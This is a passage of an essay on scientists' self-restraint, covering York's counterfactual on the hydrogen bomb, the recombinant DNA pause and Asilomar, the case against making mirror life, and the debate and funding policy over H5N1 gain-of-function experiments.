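Even if the Soviet Union was certain to build the bomb, the United States didn't necessarily have to start in 1950. In an argument he expanded in his 1976 book *The Advisors*, York grants Sakharov's main point, that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint, and asks how much harm that would have done.

According to York, the Soviet Union first tested a design comparable to Mike's in November 1955, three years after the Americans. People often take an earlier Soviet test, on 12 August 1953, as proof that the Soviets were only ten months behind, because that bomb got part of its energy from fusion. York says it was only some tens of times as powerful as a standard atomic bomb, and probably weaker than a 500-kiloton American bomb that used fission alone and was tested in November 1952.

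York then supposes that the United States held back on the hydrogen bomb in 1950, improved its atomic bombs, and began a crash programme only after detecting the Soviet test of August 1953. He compares two versions of this scenario with what actually happened.

| First test of a multimegaton hydrogen bomb | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
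| United States | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| Soviet Union | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

In the most probable alternative, the Soviets take longer because they cannot learn from an American explosion that a much better design exists, or analyse its fallout. In the worst one, they keep to their real schedule, and the Americans finish between two months ahead of them and five months behind. York thinks a five-month gap would hardly have mattered, since a country needs several years to turn a successful test into a large stock of weapons, and the United States could produce them faster. Meanwhile, the United States would have had plenty of atomic bombs.

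York also sees a possible benefit in a delay of a few years, which Teller had dismissed in 1945. It might have left the decision to Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in limiting arms than Truman and Stalin had been. York puts the chance of a good outcome at much less than even, but thinks it was worth a small risk.

His dates for the American programme are the weakest part of the argument. He assumes that physicists starting in 1953 would have reached something like the Teller-Ulam design about as quickly as they did. Better computers and the results of the boosting tests would have helped them. But Bethe described the design as a kind of miracle that it would be folly to count on, and said that nobody could have reached it by continuing with Teller's earlier approach. If Sakharov had thought of it in 1954 and no American had until 1958, the Soviet Union would have been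 years ahead.

The Soviet dates are uncertain as well. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* says that historians need more declassified documents to determine how the Soviets reached their own version of the design. American restraint would have delayed the Soviets, as York supposes, if they relied on information from Mike, but it might not have if they worked out the design alone. Many Americans feared in 1950 that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for the Soviets at Los Alamos, had given away the secret of the hydrogen bomb. An article on the website of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) points out that Fuchs could have passed on only Teller's mistaken early ideas, and that any real secrets reached the Soviets through the early American test.

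York's argument about safety is still the stronger one, because the case for waiting doesn't depend on the United States getting the hydrogen bomb first. The United States had about 300 atomic bombs in 1950 and was building many more. A Soviet leader with the first few hydrogen bombs in 1955 would still have faced the destruction of his cities if he attacked. But York knew the test dates when he wrote. Truman had to decide a few months after a Soviet atomic test that had surprised nearly everyone in Washington, and it was reasonable for him to fear a longer Soviet lead than York allows. The prediction that the Soviets would build the bomb anyway was therefore fairly good, but it was a much weaker reason for refusing even to ask them about an agreement.

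### Influence from inside

Bethe had hoped that working at Los Alamos would let him promote disarmament. He gained influence, though not over the hydrogen bomb. In 1958 he led a government panel that studied how well the United States could detect Soviet nuclear tests. That summer he advised the American delegation in Geneva, where Western and Soviet experts agreed that a network of monitoring stations could police a test ban. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing late that year. The pause lasted until 1961, and in 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned all tests except those underground.

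Bethe could do this work because he understood the weapons and officials trusted him. They trusted him partly because he reported his findings honestly. In 1959 he confirmed another physicist's theory that a country could muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a huge cavity. He presented the theory to the Soviets in Geneva even though it weakened the case for the test ban he wanted.

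It is much less clear that Bethe needed to work on the hydrogen bomb to earn that trust, since he had already run the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos during the war. Rabi, who with Fermi wrote the harshest criticism of the bomb and took no part in designing it, later chaired Eisenhower's science advisers, and in October 1957 he urged the president to seek an end to testing. But Oppenheimer lost his clearance, and his influence with it, after officials decided that he had shown too little enthusiasm for the bomb. A physicist in 1950 could reasonably have feared such treatment, so working on the bomb may have protected Bethe's influence, even if Rabi kept his without doing so.

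Sakharov had even better access, with mixed results. When he pleaded with Khrushchev to cancel a test, Khrushchev told him at a banquet to "leave politics to us". Sakharov later had some part in persuading Soviet officials to accept the 1963 treaty. Insiders on both sides had the most success when their governments had their own reasons to agree. The treaty reduced fallout, which frightened voters, and let the laboratories keep testing underground. It didn't limit the number of weapons, and by then the American stockpile exceeded 25,000.

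In 1995, on the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, Bethe called on scientists in every country to stop creating, developing, improving and manufacturing nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. He thought individual scientists could make a difference by withholding their skills, even before governments agreed to stop. This is hard to reconcile with what he had told himself in 1950, that somebody else would do the work if he didn't. But by 1995 the race with the Soviet Union, his stated reason for continuing, was over, and he was asking all scientists to refuse, including those who might otherwise take over the work.

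## Recombinant DNA and mirror life: biologists who stopped

More than twenty years before Bethe asked scientists to withhold their skills, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, held back one of his own experiments. Berg was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. In 1971 he planned to join its DNA to the DNA of a virus that infects bacteria, and to put the result into *E. coli*. Biologists call DNA combined from different organisms recombinant DNA. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and telephoned to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that escaped bacteria might carry tumour genes into people.

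Berg thought this unlikely, but after asking colleagues he couldn't rule it out, and he postponed the experiment. He still joined the two kinds of DNA in a test tube and published the result in 1972, leaving out only the step that worried Pollack. He lost little by holding back, but his decision also did very little to protect people. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much easier way to put foreign DNA into bacteria, and other laboratories could soon do what Berg had declined to do.

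Berg looked for an agreement, though he could have concluded that his refusal was now pointless. The National Academy of Sciences had asked him to head a study group, whose members included Cohen and Boyer, according to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*. In a letter to the journal Science in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues urged everyone in the field "to join us in agreeing not to initiate" two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses into bacteria.

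Many scientists protested, but the pause was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Szilard had failed to get a similar agreement among a handful of physicists in 1939. The biologists asked for less, since they wanted to postpone only two kinds of experiment. They also had no reason to think an enemy would win a war by going first. The people best placed to do the experiments had signed the letter, so nobody could suspect them of trying to hold back competitors while going ahead themselves.

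### Asilomar and its critics

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. They urged caution because they knew so little that the hazards were extremely hard to estimate. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead, with containment that matched the estimated risk. Low-risk experiments would need only ordinary good laboratory practice, while riskier ones would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside them. The scientists wanted to keep postponing a few experiments they thought too dangerous for any containment they had. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued rules along these lines.

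Biologists often hold up Asilomar as a model of scientists governing themselves. The historian Luis Campos called it "incredibly messy and human" in an interview for *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). He said that Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and that the participants began to draw up guidelines only after lawyers brought up liability. If he is right, some of them were protecting themselves as well as the public. This suggests that conscience alone might not have produced the guidelines, though it doesn't make the guidelines worse.

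Campos also says that technical talk dominated the meeting and that nobody discussed the people the technology would affect. The organisers had planned a narrow agenda that left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The published statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), describes the meeting's purpose as reviewing progress and discussing how to deal with "potential biohazards". Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private.

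Leaving out weapons was a serious mistake. The Soviet Union was then setting up a secret programme to make them using genetic engineering, so the pause was universal only among scientists who worked in the open. The organisers had a better excuse for keeping the decision among experts, since a wider group might never have agreed on anything in four days. But ordinary people proved able to handle the question. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied them. The panel let the work proceed with some extra precautions.

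Evidence then weakened the case for strict rules. Government researchers fed mice *E. coli* containing the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, which is close to what Pollack had worried about, and the mice didn't become infected. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in the late 1970s and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Berg's fear had been largely mistaken, but he wasn't wrong to act on it, because he had asked for time to investigate the danger and scientists used that time to do so.

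### Why biologists gave up on mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed units. A mirror organism, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms of all these molecules.

In February 2019 about thirty synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a favourite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass, a biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, told Ornes. They hoped the bacteria would make long-lasting drugs. The foundation made two awards totalling nearly $4 million for work towards synthetic mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, shared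 in the funding. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* reports that George Church of Harvard had earlier promoted mirror life as contained by its own chemistry, because it would not interact with other life.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, came to think that this separateness was the danger. In February 2022 he described his worry over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman couldn't reassure him, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists Relman consulted. Glass remembers that the 2019 meeting included no immunologists. By early 2024 a growing group was trying to disprove the idea that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. As Glass went through the arguments, he "started feeling ill", because he saw that much of his work over the previous twenty years might be leading to a catastrophe.

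In December 2024 the group published its conclusions in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues). The paper explains that immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules. A defence that fits natural molecules may not fit reversed ones, just as a left-hand glove doesn't fit a right hand, so an infection could spread through a body that barely responded to it. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not eat them. The 38 authors could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

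Most of the authors had begun as sceptics, and some had wanted to make mirror life themselves. Adamala stopped her work on mirror cells and told the New York Times, "We're not going to do it" (quoted by ZME Science). McCarty and Moorhouse, in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, name the biochemist Michael Kay as another author who had once pursued the idea. Giving up a project, like resigning, is better evidence than a warning alone that someone believes a technology is dangerous. But these researchers gave up less than Rotblat, who left his job during a war, because mirror life was a distant goal and they kept their laboratories.

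None of these biologists chose to build mirror bacteria carefully before someone more reckless did. Adamala and colleagues considered safeguards and found them inadequate. Accidents happen even in high-security laboratories, and once one team had succeeded, others could copy its methods without its precautions.

Comparing the risks with and without a developer gives the same answer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone else will eventually make mirror bacteria, and a 30% chance of catastrophe if they do. A careful laboratory that was sure to succeed would then reduce the overall risk only if it kept the chance of catastrophe below 3%, including any catastrophe caused by its imitators. These figures are invented, but almost any figures give this result when few people are trying and the first success makes the next one easier.

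### Is the danger exaggerated?

Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, thinks the alarm is premature. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (2025), he points out that his group needed nearly four years to make a single fragment of mirror protein, and that nobody can yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. He worries that restrictions would delay useful medicines. Mirror molecules break down slowly in the body and provoke a milder immune response, and researchers are developing dozens of them as possible drugs.

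Zhu compares a moratorium on such research to banning molecular cloning long before it produced insulin. The history of cloning only partly supports him. Biologists paused some cloning experiments in 1974, and four years later bacteria were making human insulin. The short pause did no visible harm to medicine, though a lasting ban might have done a lot.

Zhu is also partly arguing against a proposal that his opponents haven't made. Adamala and colleagues want no new restrictions on most research with mirror molecules, and Zhu agrees that nobody should create organisms that endanger health or the environment. They disagree about where research should stop. Since 2016, Zhu has been trying to make a simplified mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that cells use to make proteins, because he expects it to speed up drug discovery. Adamala would stop short of ribosomes, which she considers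 too close to a mirror organism. Under her limit, Zhu would have to give up a project he has worked on for ten years, so he would lose far more than most of the people who favour it.

Other critics doubt that mirror bacteria would be dangerous even if someone made them. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, says they would be "at a gross competitive disadvantage". *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from mathematical models in which mirror organisms struggle to find usable food and natural microbes outcompete them. According to a reply posted from Relman's account on the annotation site Hypothesis, the models neglect the mirror bacteria's main advantage, which is that they would escape the predators and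 viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check, so a shortage of food would matter much less to them.

Some immunologists may also be too confident in the warning. Bacteria carry chains of sugars called glycans, which occur naturally in both left- and right-handed forms, and immune systems can recognise both. A whole mirror bacterium might therefore provoke a stronger response than the single mirror molecules that researchers have tested. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, discussed this idea with Ireland (2026) for *Danger in the mirror*. He wants laboratories to test it soon, using experiments that don't bring anyone closer to making mirror life.

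Such experiments could narrow the disagreement but probably not end it. Experts convened by the UK Government Office for Science in January 2025 noted that many of the risks would not be understood unless mirror life were created, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*. Researchers in the 1970s could test their fears with weakened bacteria in caged mice, but an equivalent test for mirror life would require the organism that biologists are trying not to create.

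People can agree not to make mirror bacteria even if they disagree about how dangerous they are. A sceptic might be 99% sure that mirror bacteria would be harmless, but accept a 1% chance that they would kill a tenth of humanity. With about 8 billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 8 million lives. The sceptic would need a huge benefit to justify going ahead, and Adamala and colleagues say there isn't one, because chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror cells.

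Zhu's best reply is that this reasoning would justify banning far too much, since someone can imagine a small chance of disaster from many lines of research in physics, computer science and biology. His objection is a good one against limits on ribosomes, which might have large benefits of their own, but much weaker against a ban on whole mirror organisms, whose benefits are slight and mostly available by other methods.

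### What institutions decided in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, fifty years after the original meeting, participants at the Spirit of Asilomar conference signed a statement against creating mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the recommendations of Adamala and colleagues that September. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe, and Renaissance Philanthropy made a similar announcement in November. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, Ireland reported.

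Discussion at a US National Academies workshop in September 2025 was more divided. According to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), speakers said significant evidence about the threat was lacking, and some asked for clear technical milestones at which researchers would stop and weigh the risks. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which requested the workshop and whose advisers include several co-authors of the 2024 warning, did not get a unanimous endorsement.

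In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for a global forum to define "red lines" well before mirror life becomes feasible, according to the encyclopedia article *Mirror-image life*. In June, two microbiologists who hadn't signed the 2024 article weighed the risks and benefits using a method they had developed for experiments on infectious agents (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2026, *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*). They found mirror molecules worth pursuing but concluded that the risks of mirror organisms "currently far outweigh the benefits". Their conclusion is useful support because they had no earlier verdict on mirror life to defend.

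Most of these decisions are recommendations. Fady told Ireland he was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not imposed an immediate moratorium, even on research aimed directly at creating mirror life. Funders can withhold their own money, but they can't stop a laboratory that finds money elsewhere.

### The conditions that made stopping possible

Both groups of biologists had advantages that the bomb physicists lacked, though they didn't have all the same ones.

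| | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Mirror life in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories that had to stop | Few, and signers of the letter ran several of them | None known to be still trying to make a mirror organism |
| Funding | Mostly public | Mostly public, including grants from the United States, China and the European Union |
| Commercial value | Small, but about to grow | Small so far |
| Distance from the feared product | Scientists could already do the experiments | Probably 10 to 30 years |
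| Substitutes | Few, since the technique itself was the attraction | Chemical methods for making mirror molecules |
| Intended length | Until scientists had assessed the hazards | Indefinite, unless strong evidence of safety appears |

The availability of substitutes helps explain why biologists paused recombinant DNA work only temporarily but would give up mirror cells for good. Recombinant DNA let them study genes in ways nothing else could, so they wanted to resume as soon as they safely could. A temporary pause is also easier to accept when people expect to go back to work, as influenza researchers did after pausing their experiments in 2012. Giving up mirror cells permanently is less painful because chemists no longer need them to make mirror molecules, as Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate and co-author of the warning, points out in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025).

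The scientists who warned against mirror life don't all describe the stop as equally permanent. Mark Davis, an immunologist, told Stanford University (2024) that by thinking about mirror life now "we can prevent that future completely". Craig Venter, whose institute built the first bacterial cell with a synthetic genome, called for a halt until scientists understand the risks, according to JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria*. In practice the two positions may be much the same, because without making a mirror organism, scientists may never understand its risks well enough to go ahead.

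Commercial value could undo the agreement. In November 1974, during the first pause, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique, and in 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech to sell products made with it. By then, a request to stop would have met much stiffer resistance. Proposals to slow AI development face a similar problem now, because they ask companies to hold back products that earn them billions. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a symposium where researchers in Japan have already discussed the economic value of mirror life. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass imagines a future drug company that promises to build mirror life safely and says, "trust us, we'll keep this bio-contained." The biologists rejected that argument in 2024, but the company would have investors supporting it.

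A lasting stop also has to hold in every country. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommends that the United States work openly with China above all, because an agreement among allies alone might provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. That is good advice, and cooperation has a better chance here than it had between Truman and Stalin. Zhu and his Western critics already agree about mirror organisms, and neither country would gain a usable weapon from bacteria that could kill its own people too. Even so, two scientists who helped write the warning argue in Think Global Health that scientists' self-restraint won't be enough without durable policy.

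In July 2026 Adamala and her colleague Aaron Engelhart announced a synthetic cell with a complete life cycle, assembled from non-living components, according to the University of Minnesota's *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* (2026). The cell has the ordinary handedness, isn't alive, and needs constant deliveries of food and ribosomes, as Quanta Magazine explains. Adamala's work is consistent with her position, since she and her co-authors said in 2024 that most research on synthetic cells should continue. But Zhu proposed deciding on stricter rules when the first self-replicating cell is built from biological parts, and Adamala's work brings that point closer. As mirror life becomes easier to make, preventing it will depend more on rules that most governments haven't yet written.

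## Bird flu experiments defended as protection

The biologists who gave up on mirror bacteria decided that no benefit would justify making them, but two virologists who had made a dangerous virus said in 2011 that the benefits justified it. H5N1 bird flu had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo, separately investigated whether it could become able to spread through the air between mammals. Each produced an altered virus that spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The US government helped pay for both studies.

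Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta that September, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. Two of his critics, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), quote him in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* as saying he had created "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He defended the work with the protection argument, that making a danger under controlled conditions reduces a danger from nature. If health officials knew which genetic changes let bird flu spread between mammals, they could look for those changes in birds and human patients, and start on vaccines against the most worrying strains.

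Someone who accepts that argument can call a virus dangerous and still create it without being inconsistent. Whether the work is justified depends on how much risk the laboratory adds and how much the results reduce the risk from natural viruses.

### Publication and the researchers' pause

Studies like these are called gain-of-function experiments because they give an organism new abilities. They are also dual-use research, meaning that their results can be used to protect people or to harm them. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, feared that someone could use the details to make a weapon. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals omit those details. In March 2012, after reading revised versions, the board supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared that year.

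*COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* describes a 60-day pause that flu researchers including Fouchier and Kawaoka announced in January 2012 on work that might make H5N1 more transmissible. They extended the pause and resumed work in January 2013. Like the biologists before Asilomar, they stopped voluntarily to allow a debate. But they had already done the experiments in question, and in their announcement they wrote about explaining the benefits of the research, not about investigating whether those benefits existed.

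In October 2014, the US government imposed its own pause on new funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better at spreading through the air between mammals. Research on natural strains could continue unless it was likely to have either effect.

### Expected deaths per laboratory-year

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, a health security expert, supported the funding pause and wanted an impartial calculation of the risk. They made a rough estimate in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014). US high-containment laboratories had reported four staff infections over about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year for each laboratory. If a worker caught a transmissible flu virus, they put the chance that it would escape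 control at 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% that a laboratory would start a pandemic in a given year.

Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby applied that range to a population of about 7 billion and assumed that the virus would kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. They estimated that a pandemic would kill 2 million to 1.4 billion people, and that expected deaths per laboratory-year were 2,000 to 1.4 million. The 2 million looks like a mistake, since their inputs give about 17 million, and only a number of that size produces the 2,000.

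Fouchier replied in January 2015, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, that an infection would spread beyond his laboratory less than once in 33 billion years. He accepted the same starting range for the chance of spread, then made several adjustments.

| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of staff infections | 4 in 2,044 laboratory-years | Fewer than 1 in 70,000 person-years, for a staff of 10 | 14-fold |
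| Safer equipment and training | No adjustment | Assumed to prevent 90% of infections | 10-fold |
| Vaccinated staff | No adjustment | 65% protection | 3-fold |
| Drugs after exposure | No adjustment | 80% protection | 5-fold |
| Infected worker gives off less virus | No adjustment | 1% of the usual amount | 100-fold |
| Quarantine | No adjustment | At most one contact instead of about 100 | 100-fold |
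| Virus spreads less well in people | No adjustment | Half as well | 2-fold |

Together these adjustments make Fouchier's estimate of the risk about 40 million times lower. A factor of 100,000 comes from three round numbers for equipment, reduced virus shedding and quarantine. Fouchier admitted that nobody knew how much his equipment helped and said he was assuming it cut the risk at least tenfold.

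He was right that the average American laboratory does not represent the risk at his, where staff worked in pairs and through sealed gloves. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that an assessor should give some credit for these precautions. But they called his factors for equipment and quarantine arbitrary, and thought vaccines and drugs would cut an infected worker's shedding five- to eightfold, not a hundredfold. They also said he had counted some protection twice, because many of the workers in the original infection record were already vaccinated.

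Fouchier pointed out that none of the four recorded infections involved a virus. But zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15% a year, not much below the 0.2% he was rejecting.

Suppose an assessor accepts Fouchier's infection record and his figures for vaccines, drugs and weaker spread, but uses 8 instead of 100 for reduced shedding and counts no reduction in risk from equipment or quarantine. With Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures for the severity of a pandemic, the expected toll is between 0.5 and about 600 deaths per laboratory-year. That is far below Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper estimate, but still a lot for one laboratory to impose on people who haven't agreed to it.

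Fouchier's figure also holds only if every accident happens inside his laboratory. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff sent out material without realising that it contained anthrax, Ebola or a dangerous flu virus. If such a mistake infected someone only once in 100,000 years, and the virus then had a 5% chance of spreading, the risk would be 1 in 2 million a year, more than 16,000 times Fouchier's figure. The calculation about igniting the atmosphere also depended on assumptions that could have been wrong.

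The National Institutes of Health (NIH) hired Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits independently. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1%, and thought deliberate misuse was about as serious a risk as accidents. For a single laboratory, this suggests less danger than Lipsitch and Inglesby feared, but far more than Fouchier calculated. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017), two of Gryphon's staff, Ritterson and Casagrande, later called for more research on laboratory safety.

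### What health officials did with the results

Fouchier also argued that the next pandemic is much more likely to come from nature, since natural flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years. This makes the protection argument look promising. If the yearly chance of a natural pandemic is about 3.3% and a laboratory adds 0.01%, the research has to reduce the harm from natural pandemics by only about 0.3% to offset the added risk, assuming that both kinds are equally deadly. If the laboratory adds 0.1%, the reduction has to be about 3%. Either might be achievable, but only if the results lead officials to make better decisions.

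Health officials did use the results. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, told a workshop that officials had decided to develop a vaccine against an H5 strain circulating in Cambodia because of genetic markers identified by gain-of-function research (National Academies, *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research*, 2015). The CDC sent teams to Cambodia partly because of mutations known from ferret studies, and used such markers to judge the threat from another bird flu, H7N9. It also uses them in its tool for ranking flu viruses. *Influenza gain-of-function experiments* (Schultz-Cherry, Webby and colleagues, 2014) gives further examples from the choice and manufacture of vaccine strains.

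None of this shows that the decisions were better. Nobody had ever identified a pandemic flu strain in advance, so officials couldn't check whether the strains they singled out were the most dangerous. A mutation can also have different effects in different viruses. The 2009 pandemic virus lacked one of the best-known warning signs, so officials who had seen it in pigs beforehand might have dismissed it.

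Christophe Fraser, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, told the same workshop that scientists had recognised H5N1, H7N9, MERS and Ebola as threats before any experiments of this kind. He thought the world mainly lacked prompt reporting and rapid tests. Fouchier answered that people were expecting a lot from papers published only in 2012, whose follow-up work had twice been shut down. Fraser replied that he was questioning the risk, not the science. Fouchier's answer is a reasonable defence of basic science, whose benefits often come late, but a weaker defence of taking an unusual risk now.

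Vaccine makers disagreed about the value of gain-of-function research. Philip Dormitzer of Novartis said that it was not essential to the existing flu vaccine system but could help to speed it up. By one estimate, each week's delay in the 2009 vaccine led to at least 300,000 additional American cases. Peter Hale of the Foundation for Vaccine Research thought the benefit was tiny at most and not worth the risk.

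Fouchier's reassurances about safety also weaken his claims about benefits. By 2015 he was arguing that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well between people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied with an example in which only a quarter of the viruses that spread between ferrets are dangerous to humans. Making these viruses would then be a quarter as risky as if all of them were dangerous, but officials who looked for the same mutations in nature would raise a false alarm three times out of four.

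*Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* (Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues, 2015) found that transmission in ferrets explained 66% of the variation in how easily different types of flu spread among humans. Ferret experiments are therefore informative about human transmission, which makes the research more useful but also gives more reason to worry about the viruses.

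Lipsitch and Inglesby suspected that Fouchier had changed his description of the virus to make the work seem safer. Michael Imperiale, a member of the advisory board, also complained in 2012 that Fouchier's new account didn't match the original paper. This is some evidence of insincerity, but Fouchier may have exaggerated in Malta and then corrected himself.

### Could safer experiments have given the same protection?

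In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Lipsitch and Galvani apply the Nuremberg Code, a founding statement of medical research ethics. They read it as allowing experiments that endanger human life only if the benefits offset the risk and can't be gained by safer means. Lipsitch and Inglesby add that the experiments should be compared with other uses of the same money, such as surveillance, new treatments or safer virology. Those might bring unexpected benefits too, so the hope of a surprise discovery doesn't favour the dangerous experiment.

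Safer methods could not have produced one result, the proof that H5N1 could spread through the air between mammals, because that required making a virus that did. But some governments were already stockpiling H5N1 vaccine before the experiments, and Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no sign that the proof had changed anyone's preparations.

The case for dangerous work was stronger in coronavirus research. Ralph Baric, a coronavirus researcher, reported that safer methods had found one bat virus capable of infecting human cells, while gain-of-function work found a second. Existing vaccines and antibodies failed against both, which is useful to know before an outbreak. Yet Baric said he wouldn't try to make human coronaviruses more transmissible even if he had a perfect animal model. Someone can believe in the protection argument and still think it doesn't justify experiments like Fouchier's.

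### Protection is not replaceability

Fouchier could defend his work as protection without claiming that another laboratory would do it if he refused. If he had been the only flu virologist in the world, he couldn't have made that claim, but the protection argument would have been at its strongest, because nobody else could have supplied the knowledge. When rivals are about to run the same experiment, a scientist can say that taking part adds little danger, but has to admit that it also adds little protection. Kawaoka and Fouchier reached the same general conclusion at about the same time, so their experiments created two dangerous viruses but produced much less than twice the knowledge that one experiment would have.

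The mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in wild strains, though not all in the same one, so a similar virus might have evolved anyway. But making one in a laboratory adds to the natural risk instead of replacing it. George could keep the keen chemist out of a job by taking it himself, whereas infecting ferrets in Rotterdam doesn't make birds less likely to catch flu. The total risk falls only if people use the results to prevent or limit outbreaks.

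A defender of the research therefore needs evidence of better vaccines, earlier warnings or lives saved, and evidence about competitors can't substitute for it. The same is true of AI developers who say they must build advanced models to study their dangers.

### From review to a funding ban

In December 2017 the NIH lifted the funding pause and began requiring an extra review for grants that proposed making viruses more dangerous. A health department panel was supposed to weigh the risks against the benefits, but it reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them, according to Reason (2025). A broader policy followed in 2024, but the government "quickly rescinded" it (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025).

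By then the Covid-19 pandemic, whose origin people still dispute, had made laboratory accidents a political issue. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" and in places without adequate oversight, and to suspend it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. He gave officials 120 days to write the policy, but they took more than a year.

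The White House approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 20 July 2026. The policy bans federal funding for research that is likely to produce any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more transmissible and changing which species it infects, so a proposal to repeat the 2011 experiments would almost certainly fail. The ban also covers creating mirror organisms. An independent body must review projects that might fall under the ban before an agency can fund them.

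Officials have thus largely rejected the protection argument for the riskiest experiments, but a footnote in the policy tells them to weigh possible contributions to vaccines and treatments against the possible harm. They could ban very little or a great deal, depending on how much weight they give the footnote. Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, said that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict, and the biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall said that it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

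The policy doesn't ban privately funded experiments, since a ban would need an act of Congress, and it can't stop other governments from paying for them. American virologists may therefore start to argue that less careful laboratories abroad will do the work instead. To support this replaceability argument, they would have to show that such laboratories exist and that American work would displace theirs.

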